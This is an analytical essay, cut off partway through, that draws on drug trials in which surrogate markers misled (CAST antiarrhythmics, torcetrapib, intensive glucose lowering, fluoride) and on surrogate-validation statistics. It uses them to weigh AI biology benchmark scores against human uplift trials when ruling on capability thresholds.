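# Surrogate endpoints contradicted by clinical outcomes, and what they teach about conflicting AI benchmarks and uplift trials

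## What drug markers and AI benchmarks stand in for

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and in biology two kinds of test have given different answers. One tests the model directly by asking it questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The other gives people the model and measures what they can do with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave laboratory novices o3 and other models from the same period for eight weeks and found no significant rise in the share who completed the core steps of building a virus.

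Suppose a rule imposes duties on the developer of any model that gives novices serious help towards a biological weapon, and someone has to decide whether it covers o3. The virology score suggests that it does, but the laboratory trial at first sight suggests otherwise.

Medicine has long had disputes like this one. Drug trials often measure a marker, such as blood pressure, in place of the event that patients fear, such as a stroke. The marker is often a good guide, but not always. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), part of a glossary for drug developers, recounts how three heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats also raised the death rate. Doctors and regulators then had to work out how far to trust other markers.

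### Markers in drug trials

A clinical outcome is a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that a trial measures in place of that outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives blood pressure as an example. Many trials of different drugs showed that lowering systolic pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so the maker of a new drug can now measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see how many patients have strokes.

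Trials use surrogate endpoints partly because clinical outcomes can be slow to appear. A stroke, for example, may come years after treatment starts. Measuring clinical outcomes also takes more participants. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, points out that these outcomes have several causes and a drug acts on only some of them, which dilutes its visible effect. Rare outcomes require still more people, because most participants finish the trial without having the event. All of this adds expense, and *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, puts the price of each extra year of a trial at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. It is also unethical, once good blood pressure drugs exist, to give a placebo to people at risk of stroke in order to count the strokes. These pressures have shaped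 a large part of drug regulation, and between 2010 and 2012 the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on a surrogate endpoint.

US law classifies surrogates by how much evidence supports them. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes the statute's distinction between markers "known to predict" clinical benefit and those "reasonably likely to predict" it. The FDA calls the first kind validated, and it can support ordinary approval. The second kind can support only accelerated approval, a faster route that requires a later trial to confirm the benefit. Candidate surrogates, which researchers are still evaluating, rank below both.

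A "validated" surrogate usually has a clear biological mechanism and several randomised trials in which changing the marker also changed the outcome. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong mechanism or strong population data behind it but too few such trials. In its table, the FDA lists blood pressure in patients with hypertension under ordinary approval and the removal of amyloid plaques from the brains of Alzheimer's patients under accelerated approval. Each status applies to a marker's use in a given disease and with a given type of drug, and the FDA warns companies against assuming that it applies in another setting. Moving a marker to validated status is also slow. According to the Institute for Progress, researchers began work in 2013 to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials and finished in December 2025, although decades of trials had already measured it.

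Most surrogates predict a benefit, but some predict harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group gives the example of a delay in the heart's electrical recovery, which shows on an electrocardiogram and is a warning sign for a dangerous heart rhythm. A biology benchmark is more like that delay than like a drop in blood pressure, because a high score is a warning.

### Benchmarks, trials and thresholds

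A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored automatically, that a model performs without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 94% figure, is a benchmark of questions about laboratory problems, each with several statements from which the model must pick all the correct ones. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who lack it on the same task, as Hong and colleagues did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents contradictory uses of the word "uplift". For example, OpenAI sometimes applies it to the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

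A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or agreement imposes duties on a model's developer. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, required extra safeguards for models at its "High capability" level, meaning those that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Such thresholds concern what people could do with a model, which has to be inferred from a benchmark because benchmarks measure what the model can do alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also objects that many thresholds refer to an increase in human capabilities without saying whether the people in the comparison already have AI help. This leaves the baseline unclear, since a novice with last year's model is a very different baseline from a novice with a search engine.

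A benchmark corresponds roughly to a drug marker and an uplift trial to a clinical outcome. The match is only rough because the trial is a stand-in too. The outcome that matters is whether somebody uses a model to make a weapon, and researchers cannot test that directly. Bengio and colleagues explain that such an experiment could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead use what they call benign proxy tasks, such as synthesising a medicine or culturing low-risk bacteria. An uplift trial is still a closer stand-in than a benchmark because it involves real people and, in the better trials, real equipment.

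Developers use benchmarks for much the same reasons that drug trials use blood pressure. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model without recruiting anyone, whereas Hong and colleagues needed 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions. Rare outcomes are also a more extreme problem than in medicine, since nobody proposes to count attacks before deciding. But benchmarks lack the many earlier trials that established blood pressure as a surrogate. On the FDA's scale, a biology benchmark looks like a candidate surrogate, because it has a plausible mechanism, in that knowledge helps with laboratory work, but very few hands-on trials to test it against.

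### How to read a trial: an invented example

Suppose 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to have access to a model and the internet, and the other 100 to have access to the internet alone. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of dexterous and hardworking people in each group, so if the results differ by more than chance would readily produce, the model is the likely cause.

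Some uplift studies don't randomise every participant. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten of the participants alternated between working with models and working without them from one task to the next. That design compares each person with themselves, which is useful in a small group, but what someone learns on a task with the model can carry over to the next task without it.

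In the invented trial, 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, or 15% / 10% = 1.5. The odds ratio does the same with the odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it is (15/85) ÷ (10/90), or about 1.59. The two ratios are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common. If the groups had succeeded at 80% and 60%, the risk ratio would be 1.33 and the odds ratio 2.67. Someone who mistook that odds ratio for a risk ratio would think the model far more helpful than it was.

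Neither figure shows how much luck is in the result. For that there is the confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data tolerably well. The usual method works on the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error here is

√(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) ≈ 0.38.

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 3.18. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals computed this way would contain the true ratio. This interval contains 1, the value for no effect, so the trial has a null result, meaning that the ratio does not differ significantly from 1. The P value is about 0.29. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time, and the customary limit for significance is 5%.

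But the interval also contains 2 and 3. The data are consistent with the model reducing a novice's chances by more than a quarter, and also with it tripling them, so this null result does not show that the model has no effect.

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a significant difference only about half the time. If it tripled the rate, the chance would be about 95%. The trial would need about 270 people in each group to have 90% power to detect the doubling. These figures are large-sample approximations, and exact methods give slightly different ones. Power also depends on how many people succeed. If only 2% of novices managed the task unaided, a doubling with 100 people in each group would mean about four successes against two,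 a difference that chance often produces.

The significance limit is a choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, to guard against findings that later fail to hold up. In the invented trial, that stricter limit would cut the power to detect a doubling from about a half to about a fifth. This is sensible when the worry is hype, but it makes it harder for whoever has to rule on a model's safety to catch a dangerous one.

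*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small study, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. One reason it gives is that regulators did not face a "go/no-go" decision at the time. Detailed description can explain why a trial came out as it did, but a ruling on a threshold is a go/no-go decision and still needs an estimate of how large the effect could be.

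### Four combinations of score and trial

The evidence conflicts when a model scores high on a benchmark but a trial finds no significant uplift, or when the model scores low but the trial finds significant uplift.

| | Trial finds uplift | Trial is null |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Agreement: the threshold is probably crossed. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks are an example. | CONFLICT. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is an example. |
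| Low score | CONFLICT. The benchmark may have left out the kind of help that mattered. | Agreement: the threshold is probably not crossed, if the testers got the most out of the model and the trial had enough power. |

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked at a computer on questions taken largely from benchmarks, so it is not very surprising that the trial's result agreed with the benchmark scores.

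When a model scores high on a benchmark but a trial shows no uplift, the benchmark may measure knowledge that novices cannot use, or the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. When the model scores low but the trial shows uplift, the benchmark may have left out a relevant ability, the testers may have been worse than the people in the trial at elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to draw out what a model can do), or the trial result may be due to chance.

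A false clearance is a ruling that a threshold was not crossed when it was, and a false alarm is a ruling that it was crossed when it was not. Someone who mainly fears false clearances cannot protect against them by always ranking one kind of evidence above the other, even if they favor the trial because it is closer to the real outcome. When the benchmark score is high and the trial is null, believing the trial risks a false clearance and believing the benchmark risks a false alarm. When the score is low and the trial is positive, these risks are reversed.

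Calling a score "high" or "low" also depends on an unstated decision about where to set the threshold. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Developers who set the threshold before they see the score cannot move it afterwards to suit the result.

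### Who might have to rule

The adjudicator is the person or panel that must decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It could be a developer's own board, a national regulator or an expert panel set up under a treaty.

In practice, developers have made many of these rulings themselves, including several in 2025 that Bengio and colleagues describe. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though the company said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the capability threshold for them. Both companies in effect assumed the higher risk unless evidence ruled it out, under frameworks that they had written and could rewrite.

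Public authorities have a smaller role so far. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. McCaslin and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes tests for dangerous capabilities. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. Because this panel gives only technical feedback and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, the panel can describe conflicting evidence without having to resolve it.

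A treaty panel with the power to rule would be in a harder position than a company board. A board that imposes safeguards on its own model as a precaution has to convince only itself, and it can lift them later. The panel would have to justify its finding to a government that may want the model cleared, and that government's lawyers would probably cite the null trial first.

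## Drugs that improved a marker and failed or harmed patients

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These survivors are more likely than others to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. The link also had a plausible mechanism, since an extra beat can tip a damaged heart into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. Doctors concluded that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths.

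Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s. According to the review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence. The FDA approved three newer drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients whose arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms) were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Doctors prescribed them much more widely, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans took them each year.

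### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, were one reason for doubt. They reduced deaths after a heart attack, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an account from the trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, gives this uncertainty as the background to the study. In a pilot study of about 500 patients, researchers looked for drugs that could safely suppress extra beats. The full trial began enrolling in 1987.

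CAST had an unusual run-in, in which each patient openly took one or more of the drugs for three weeks on average while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by roughly 80 to 90% entered the trial proper. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), who then received at random either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

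The drugs had already reduced extra heartbeats in every patient who entered the comparison, including those who then took the placebo. If the drugs failed to save lives, the reason could not be that some patients' extra beats had not responded. The run-in also slightly favored the drugs, because it excluded anyone who died or fell badly ill in those first weeks.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (risk ratio 2.5, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final analysis, published in 1991, covered a mean follow-up of ten months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43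 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 and 5. Few patients in either group died of causes outside the heart.

The two groups had similar rates of fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias, heart failure and repeat heart attacks, so there was no warning from less serious events. An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the harm. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months would have seen 20 heart recordings that looked much better than before and about one extra death, which would not have seemed unusual among people who had recently had a heart attack.

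The trial continued with moricizine alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), a history of both phases, describes how the investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. In the original run-in, every patient had taken a drug, so nobody could tell whether the drug or the heart attack had caused a death. The investigators now found more deaths on moricizine than on placebo within 14 days.

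Investigators stopped CAST-II early, in 1991, partly because of those deaths and partly because there seemed little chance of showing a long-term benefit. American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo had died or gone into cardiac arrest from arrhythmia (P = 0.40). This null result makes the long-term case against moricizine weaker than the case against the other two drugs. It was still enough to end the drug's use for this purpose, because a preventive drug has to show a benefit, not just avoid being proven harmful.

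CAST tested a narrow group of patients, and the *Preliminary report* left open whether the result applied to anyone else. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from 2026, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. People can over-apply a trial that discredits a marker in one setting, just as they over-applied the marker. They could make the same mistake with a null result from a laboratory trial of novices using one generation of AI models.

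Philosophers of science often use CAST to argue that statistical evidence from trials should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) describes Holman's objection that the usual account omits the drug industry's financial interests, and that the full story isn't enough to justify that ranking. His objection seems right about how belief in the drugs spread. But it doesn't change the number of deaths, and no reasoning from mechanisms available in 1987 had predicted them.

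### Why a marker can mislead

Fleming and DeMets summarise the basic mistake in the phrase "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Patients with many extra beats died more often, and that was true throughout. But a correlation between patients only shows who is at risk. To use the marker in place of the outcome, one has to know that changing it with a particular drug will change the outcome too. They give four ways in which this can fail:

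- The marker may not be on the causal path to the outcome. If extra beats were only a sign of a scarred heart, suppressing them would leave the scar where it was.
- The disease may harm patients along several paths while the drug acts only on the one that runs through the marker. A drug could prevent every death that starts with an extra beat and do nothing about deaths from a second heart attack.
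- The marker may miss the path on which the drug acts. This can hide a real benefit, as it did with a treatment for a rare immune disorder in children.
- The drug may have effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease, and these can help or harm the patient without touching the marker.

Even when a marker lies on the only causal path from a disease to its clinical outcome, a drug can improve the marker without helping patients if the change is too small or too brief.

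Fleming and DeMets consider the drug's own effects the most plausible explanation in most cases, and the cases where patients died support this. If a marker is off the causal path, or on only one of several, that explains why a drug did no good, but not why patients in CAST who took the drug died at more than twice the rate of those who did not. The drug must have done something else, and the CAST investigators never established what it was. Fleming and DeMets admit that they too can only speculate about causes, even in hindsight.

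Of the ways a surrogate can mislead, AI benchmarks seem most prone to capturing only one of several paths to the outcome. A novice in a laboratory can fail through lack of knowledge, clumsy technique or poor planning, and written questions mostly test knowledge.

Cholesterol treatments before the 1990s show how a treatment's other effects can cancel out its benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and several kinds of drug, which lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, much as expected from the lower cholesterol, but deaths from all other causes rose by 24%, leaving total mortality 1% higher.

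### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have less heart disease. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL, the "bad" kind, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and lower LDL. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to block CETP and tested it in the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomised 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. Every patient took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib.

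After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen 72.1% and their LDL had fallen 24.9%, as intended. But the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports major cardiovascular events in 6.2% of the torcetrapib group and 5.0% of the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 1.25. For death from any cause, it was 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19. Cardiovascular causes killed 49 patients in the torcetrapib group and 35 in the comparison group, and other causes killed 40 and 20, respectively. Pfizer had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days.

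HDL and LDL both improved here, and LDL had better support as a guide to heart disease. But agreement between markers gives little reassurance when one drug moves both through the same mechanism, because any harm that does not show up in one is likely to be missing from the other.

The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average, an effect Pfizer knew about from earlier trials. This rise explains the deaths poorly, because among patients on torcetrapib, 1.5% of those with little or no rise in pressure died, against 0.9% of those with a larger rise. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) favoured aldosterone as the explanation. Torcetrapib increased this hormone, which raises blood pressure and also damages blood vessels directly. Patients whose blood salts changed most, a sign of extra aldosterone, had more cardiovascular deaths. These comparisons are suggestive at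 best, because they group patients by what happened to them after randomisation.

At the time, nobody could rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. A 2007 statement from the institute of one of the trial's investigators, published by Medical Xpress as *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, said that only a trial of another CETP blocker without torcetrapib's side effects could settle whether the approach had any value. Eli Lilly later ran such a trial. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, the new drug improved blood lipids, but 12.9% of patients on it had a major cardiovascular event, against 12.8% on placebo. Torcetrapib therefore probably failed both because the improvement in lipids did not visibly help patients and because its own side effects harmed them.

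The harm was again hard to see until late in the trial. One month before ILLUMINATE ended, the independent board monitoring its data told Pfizer there was no reason to stop. By the time the board recommended stopping, in December 2006, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group. The FDA praised Pfizer for running an outcome trial before the drug went on sale. Had it gone on sale first, doctors would have given it to the patients at highest risk, and any heart attacks it caused would have looked like the natural course of their disease.

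### Intensive glucose lowering

In type 2 diabetes, the standard marker is glycated haemoglobin, the share of haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, so bringing glucose close to normal seemed likely to prevent heart attacks.

The ACCORD trial tested intensive glucose lowering in more than 10,000 patients with diabetes and other cardiovascular risks. According to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors aimed for glycated haemoglobin below 6.0% in one group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. The groups averaged 6.4% and 7.5%. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after three and a half years, when 257 patients in that group had died, against 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

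This is weaker evidence of harm than CAST's, since the interval comes very close to 1. The main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, also slightly favoured intensive treatment. At least one of these events occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference that was not significant (hazard ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). A reader who saw only the combined outcome might have thought intensive treatment mildly promising.

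Patients on intensive treatment had more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, and more of them gained over 10 kg. Low blood sugar accounted for few of the deaths, and no particular drug clearly explained the rest. Unlike the other cases, ACCORD tested a target that doctors could reach with various drugs, and it compared two levels of blood sugar control. The result gives no reason to leave diabetes untreated, but it shows that a marker can be useful over part of its range even when the treatment needed to improve it further isn't worth its harms.

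### Fluoride and bone density

Women lose bone after the menopause, and those with less dense bones break them more often. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors used it widely for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it. Riggs and colleagues gave 202 women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures either 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo for four years, and all the women also took calcium.

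Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group relative to placebo. Women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that was not significant. Fleming and DeMets count the spinal difference as further harm, which goes beyond what the trial showed. The difference was clearer for fractures elsewhere in the skeleton, with 72 on fluoride and 24 on placebo.

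The measurements suggest why. Fluoride added spongy bone, which makes up much of the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. The new bone may also have been weaker than normal bone, and a density scan reveals little about that because it measures the amount of mineral, not how well the bone is built. A scan of only the spine would also have missed the loss in the arm.

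A later meta-analysis, *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000), broadly confirmed this, finding that fluoride increased spinal density without reducing spinal fractures, and that higher doses caused more fractures elsewhere. However, *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release form cut spinal fractures by 70 to 80%, while spinal bone mass rose by only about 5% in each treatment cycle. If that is right, the form with the smaller effect on the marker was better for patients.

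Fleming and DeMets collected many other cases. In some the drug killed people, and in others it simply did nothing for them.

| Treatment | Effect on the marker | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine, after atrial fibrillation | 50% of patients kept a normal rhythm for a year, against 25% without it | Deaths rose from 0.8% to 2.9% |
| Lidocaine, to prevent ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | Risk of the arrhythmia fell by a third | Death rate rose by a third |
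| Milrinone, for heart failure | The heart pumped more blood | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Leucovorin added to fluorouracil, for advanced colorectal cancer | Tumours shrank in 23% of patients, against 11% | Almost no difference in survival |
| Immediate instead of deferred zidovudine, for HIV | Counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, were 30 to 35 per cubic millimetre higher | Illness progressed, or the patient died, in 175 cases against 171 |

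### Markers that have held up

Some of the markers that Fleming and DeMets doubted in 1996 have since predicted clinical outcomes well, most clearly blood pressure. They accepted it for low-dose diuretics, because large trials had shown that treatment based on these drugs prevented strokes and heart attacks. They doubted it for newer classes such as calcium channel blockers, which then had no completed outcome trials in people whose only problem was high blood pressure. They also cited a study by Psaty and others that linked calcium channel blockers to more heart attacks.

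In 2020 the same two writers, with Psaty, used blood pressure as an example of a validated surrogate for trials of blood pressure drugs. They could do so because more outcome trials had been completed by then. They still warn that validation for one drug may not carry over to another, even in the same class. Blood pressure also doesn't capture every harm a drug can do. Torcetrapib raised it modestly, but that rise did not account for the deaths.

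Early HIV trials relied on the count of CD4 cells, which the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large trials and found that CD4 counts improved significantly in 7 of the 8 where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 where it did not. Treatment therefore benefited patients in 54% of the trials where the marker improved (7 of 13), only slightly more than the 50% across all 16 trials.

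Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has a much better reputation. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that the new protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs, reduced it sharply but only for a short time. By 2013 a review of HIV treatments, *Nevirapine-Based Regimens in HIV-Infected Antiretroviral-Naive Patients*, called it a "globally accepted endpoint". The same review notes that a viral load below 50 copies per millilitre predicts lasting suppression better than one below 400 or 500. Researchers had partly addressed the worry about short-lived effects by using a stricter threshold. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* (2026) lists viral suppression as a surrogate now in use for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C.

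Viral load probably succeeded as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease. A drug that suppresses the virus for years removes the source of the damage, whereas a drug that temporarily raises the CD4 count may leave the virus active. Shoko and Chikobvu (2019), in *A superiority of viral load over CD4 cell count when predicting mortality*, found that viral load also predicts deaths better than CD4 count among patients on treatment. That is useful to a doctor, but it is still a correlation between patients, like the one that misled people about extra heartbeats.

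Cholesterol also regained some credibility as a marker. Pooled results from older treatments had been disappointing, but in a Scandinavian trial simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Bone density, which misled doctors about fluoride, is now a qualified surrogate for osteoporosis trials. These reversals make it hard to sort markers into good and bad ones, since bone density can be a sound guide to drugs that build or preserve normal bone but not to a drug that builds abnormal bone.

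Surrogate failures are probably more common in teaching examples than in medical practice. CAST is memorable and has a clear lesson, while a drug that lowers blood pressure and prevents the expected number of strokes is easily forgotten. Fleming and DeMets chose their examples to argue for outcome trials, so their list shows that surrogates can fail in many diseases but not how often they do. Successes are also less visible because once regulators trust a marker, companies have little reason to run the long trials that would confirm it again.

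When a company wins approval for a drug based on a marker and nobody runs an outcome trial, a drug that does nothing for patients looks the same as one that works. Encainide and flecainide were in that position until 1989. Doctors had prescribed them widely and the heart recordings looked good, so without CAST they would probably have continued to count as successes for the marker.

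## Testing whether a marker can stand in for the outcome

Regulators cannot run a trial like CAST for every new drug. Since the 1980s, statisticians have looked for ways to use past trials to test how far doctors and regulators can rely on a marker for the next drug. An adjudicator needs the same kind of test for a benchmark before giving its score much weight.

### Why correlation is not enough

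*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Individual-level correlation means that patients with better marker values have better outcomes. Trial-level correlation measures how well a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials. CAST showed that individual-level correlation is not enough to judge a new drug.

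A marker can predict how individual patients fare even when a treatment's effect on the marker is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues cite a set of cancer trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, but the treatments' effects on shrinkage correlated very poorly with their effects on survival. One possible reason is that stronger patients respond better to treatment and also live longer regardless of treatment. Similarly, the novices in an uplift trial who get the most accurate answers from a model may also be the most careful at the bench, so their success would not show that a higher-scoring model helps a careless novice.

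In the worst case the marker improves and the outcome gets worse. Suppose that 2% of patients die when their extra heartbeats are under control and 4% die when they are not. A new drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 20% to 90%. If it did nothing else, mortality would fall from

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.6%

to

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%.

Suppose the drug also has a direct harm that kills another 5 in every 100 patients, whatever their heart rhythm. Mortality on the drug is then 7.2%, double the rate without it. Patients with suppressed beats still die less often than the others, both on the drug (7% against 9%) and off it (2% against 4%). A doctor who compared only patients on the drug would still find that suppression is associated with survival.

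*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can arise even with markers that meet several formal definitions of a surrogate. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) traced it to three causes: the treatment may have a direct effect, like the 5-point harm above; a third factor may influence both marker and outcome, which makes the marker look more important than it is; or the treatment may improve the marker in people whose outcome depends little on it.

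The last cause, which requires no direct harm, is that the drug improves the marker on average but worsens it in the patients whose survival depends on it. Suppose 80% of patients have a 1% risk of death whatever their rhythm. The other 20% never die if their extra heartbeats are suppressed and have a 20% risk of death if they are not. The drug raises suppression from 20% to 90% in the larger group but lowers it from 80% to 40% in the smaller one. Overall suppression rises from 32% to 80%, but mortality doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. A biology benchmark could mislead in the same way if a new model gained points on questions that novices rarely get stuck on but became worse at explaining the one step that stops them.

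*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better marker values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the marker in the right direction, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. Both invented drugs break the third condition, the one nobody can check without outcome data from treated patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists more recent work, including conditions that researchers can test on data and studies of how far the assumptions can be violated before the paradox becomes possible.

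### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. By his definition, a marker is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write the criteria for checking this as four formulas, where Z is the treatment, S the marker, T the true outcome and f a probability distribution:

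- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the marker.
- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the marker is related to the outcome.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once the marker's value is known, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

The fourth criterion matters most. In the first invented example, the death rate among patients with suppressed beats is 7% on the drug and 2% off it, so the marker fails it.

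In practice, markers tend to fail earlier, at the second criterion. To meet it, researchers need a trial that shows an effect on the outcome, and if they have one they no longer need the marker. Buyse and colleagues met this problem in two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The experimental treatment delayed disease progression (P = 0.013), and time to progression tracked survival very closely. But the effect on survival narrowly missed significance (P = 0.079), so strictly speaking the marker did not meet the criterion.

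The fourth criterion has a different weakness. Researchers usually check it by testing whether the treatment still has a significant effect on the outcome after they adjust for the marker. A bad marker can pass this test in a small trial because the trial lacks the power to detect the remaining effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting checklist, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* argues that the basic problem is Prentice's criterion itself.

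For a benchmark, Z is the model that a person receives, S is the model's score and T is the person's success in the laboratory. The fourth criterion then means that two models with the same score should give people the same uplift. A trial that compares one model with the internet alone cannot test this. Everyone who receives a model receives the same one, so testers cannot separate the effect of its score from the effect of that particular model. They would need at least two models that have equal scores but answer differently, such as one that explains each step and one that gives terse answers.

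Prentice's approach also cannot use trials without a significant treatment effect, even when marker and outcome agree, as Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) point out in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*. Under his criteria, the null result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could neither validate nor discredit a virology benchmark.

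### The proportion of the effect explained

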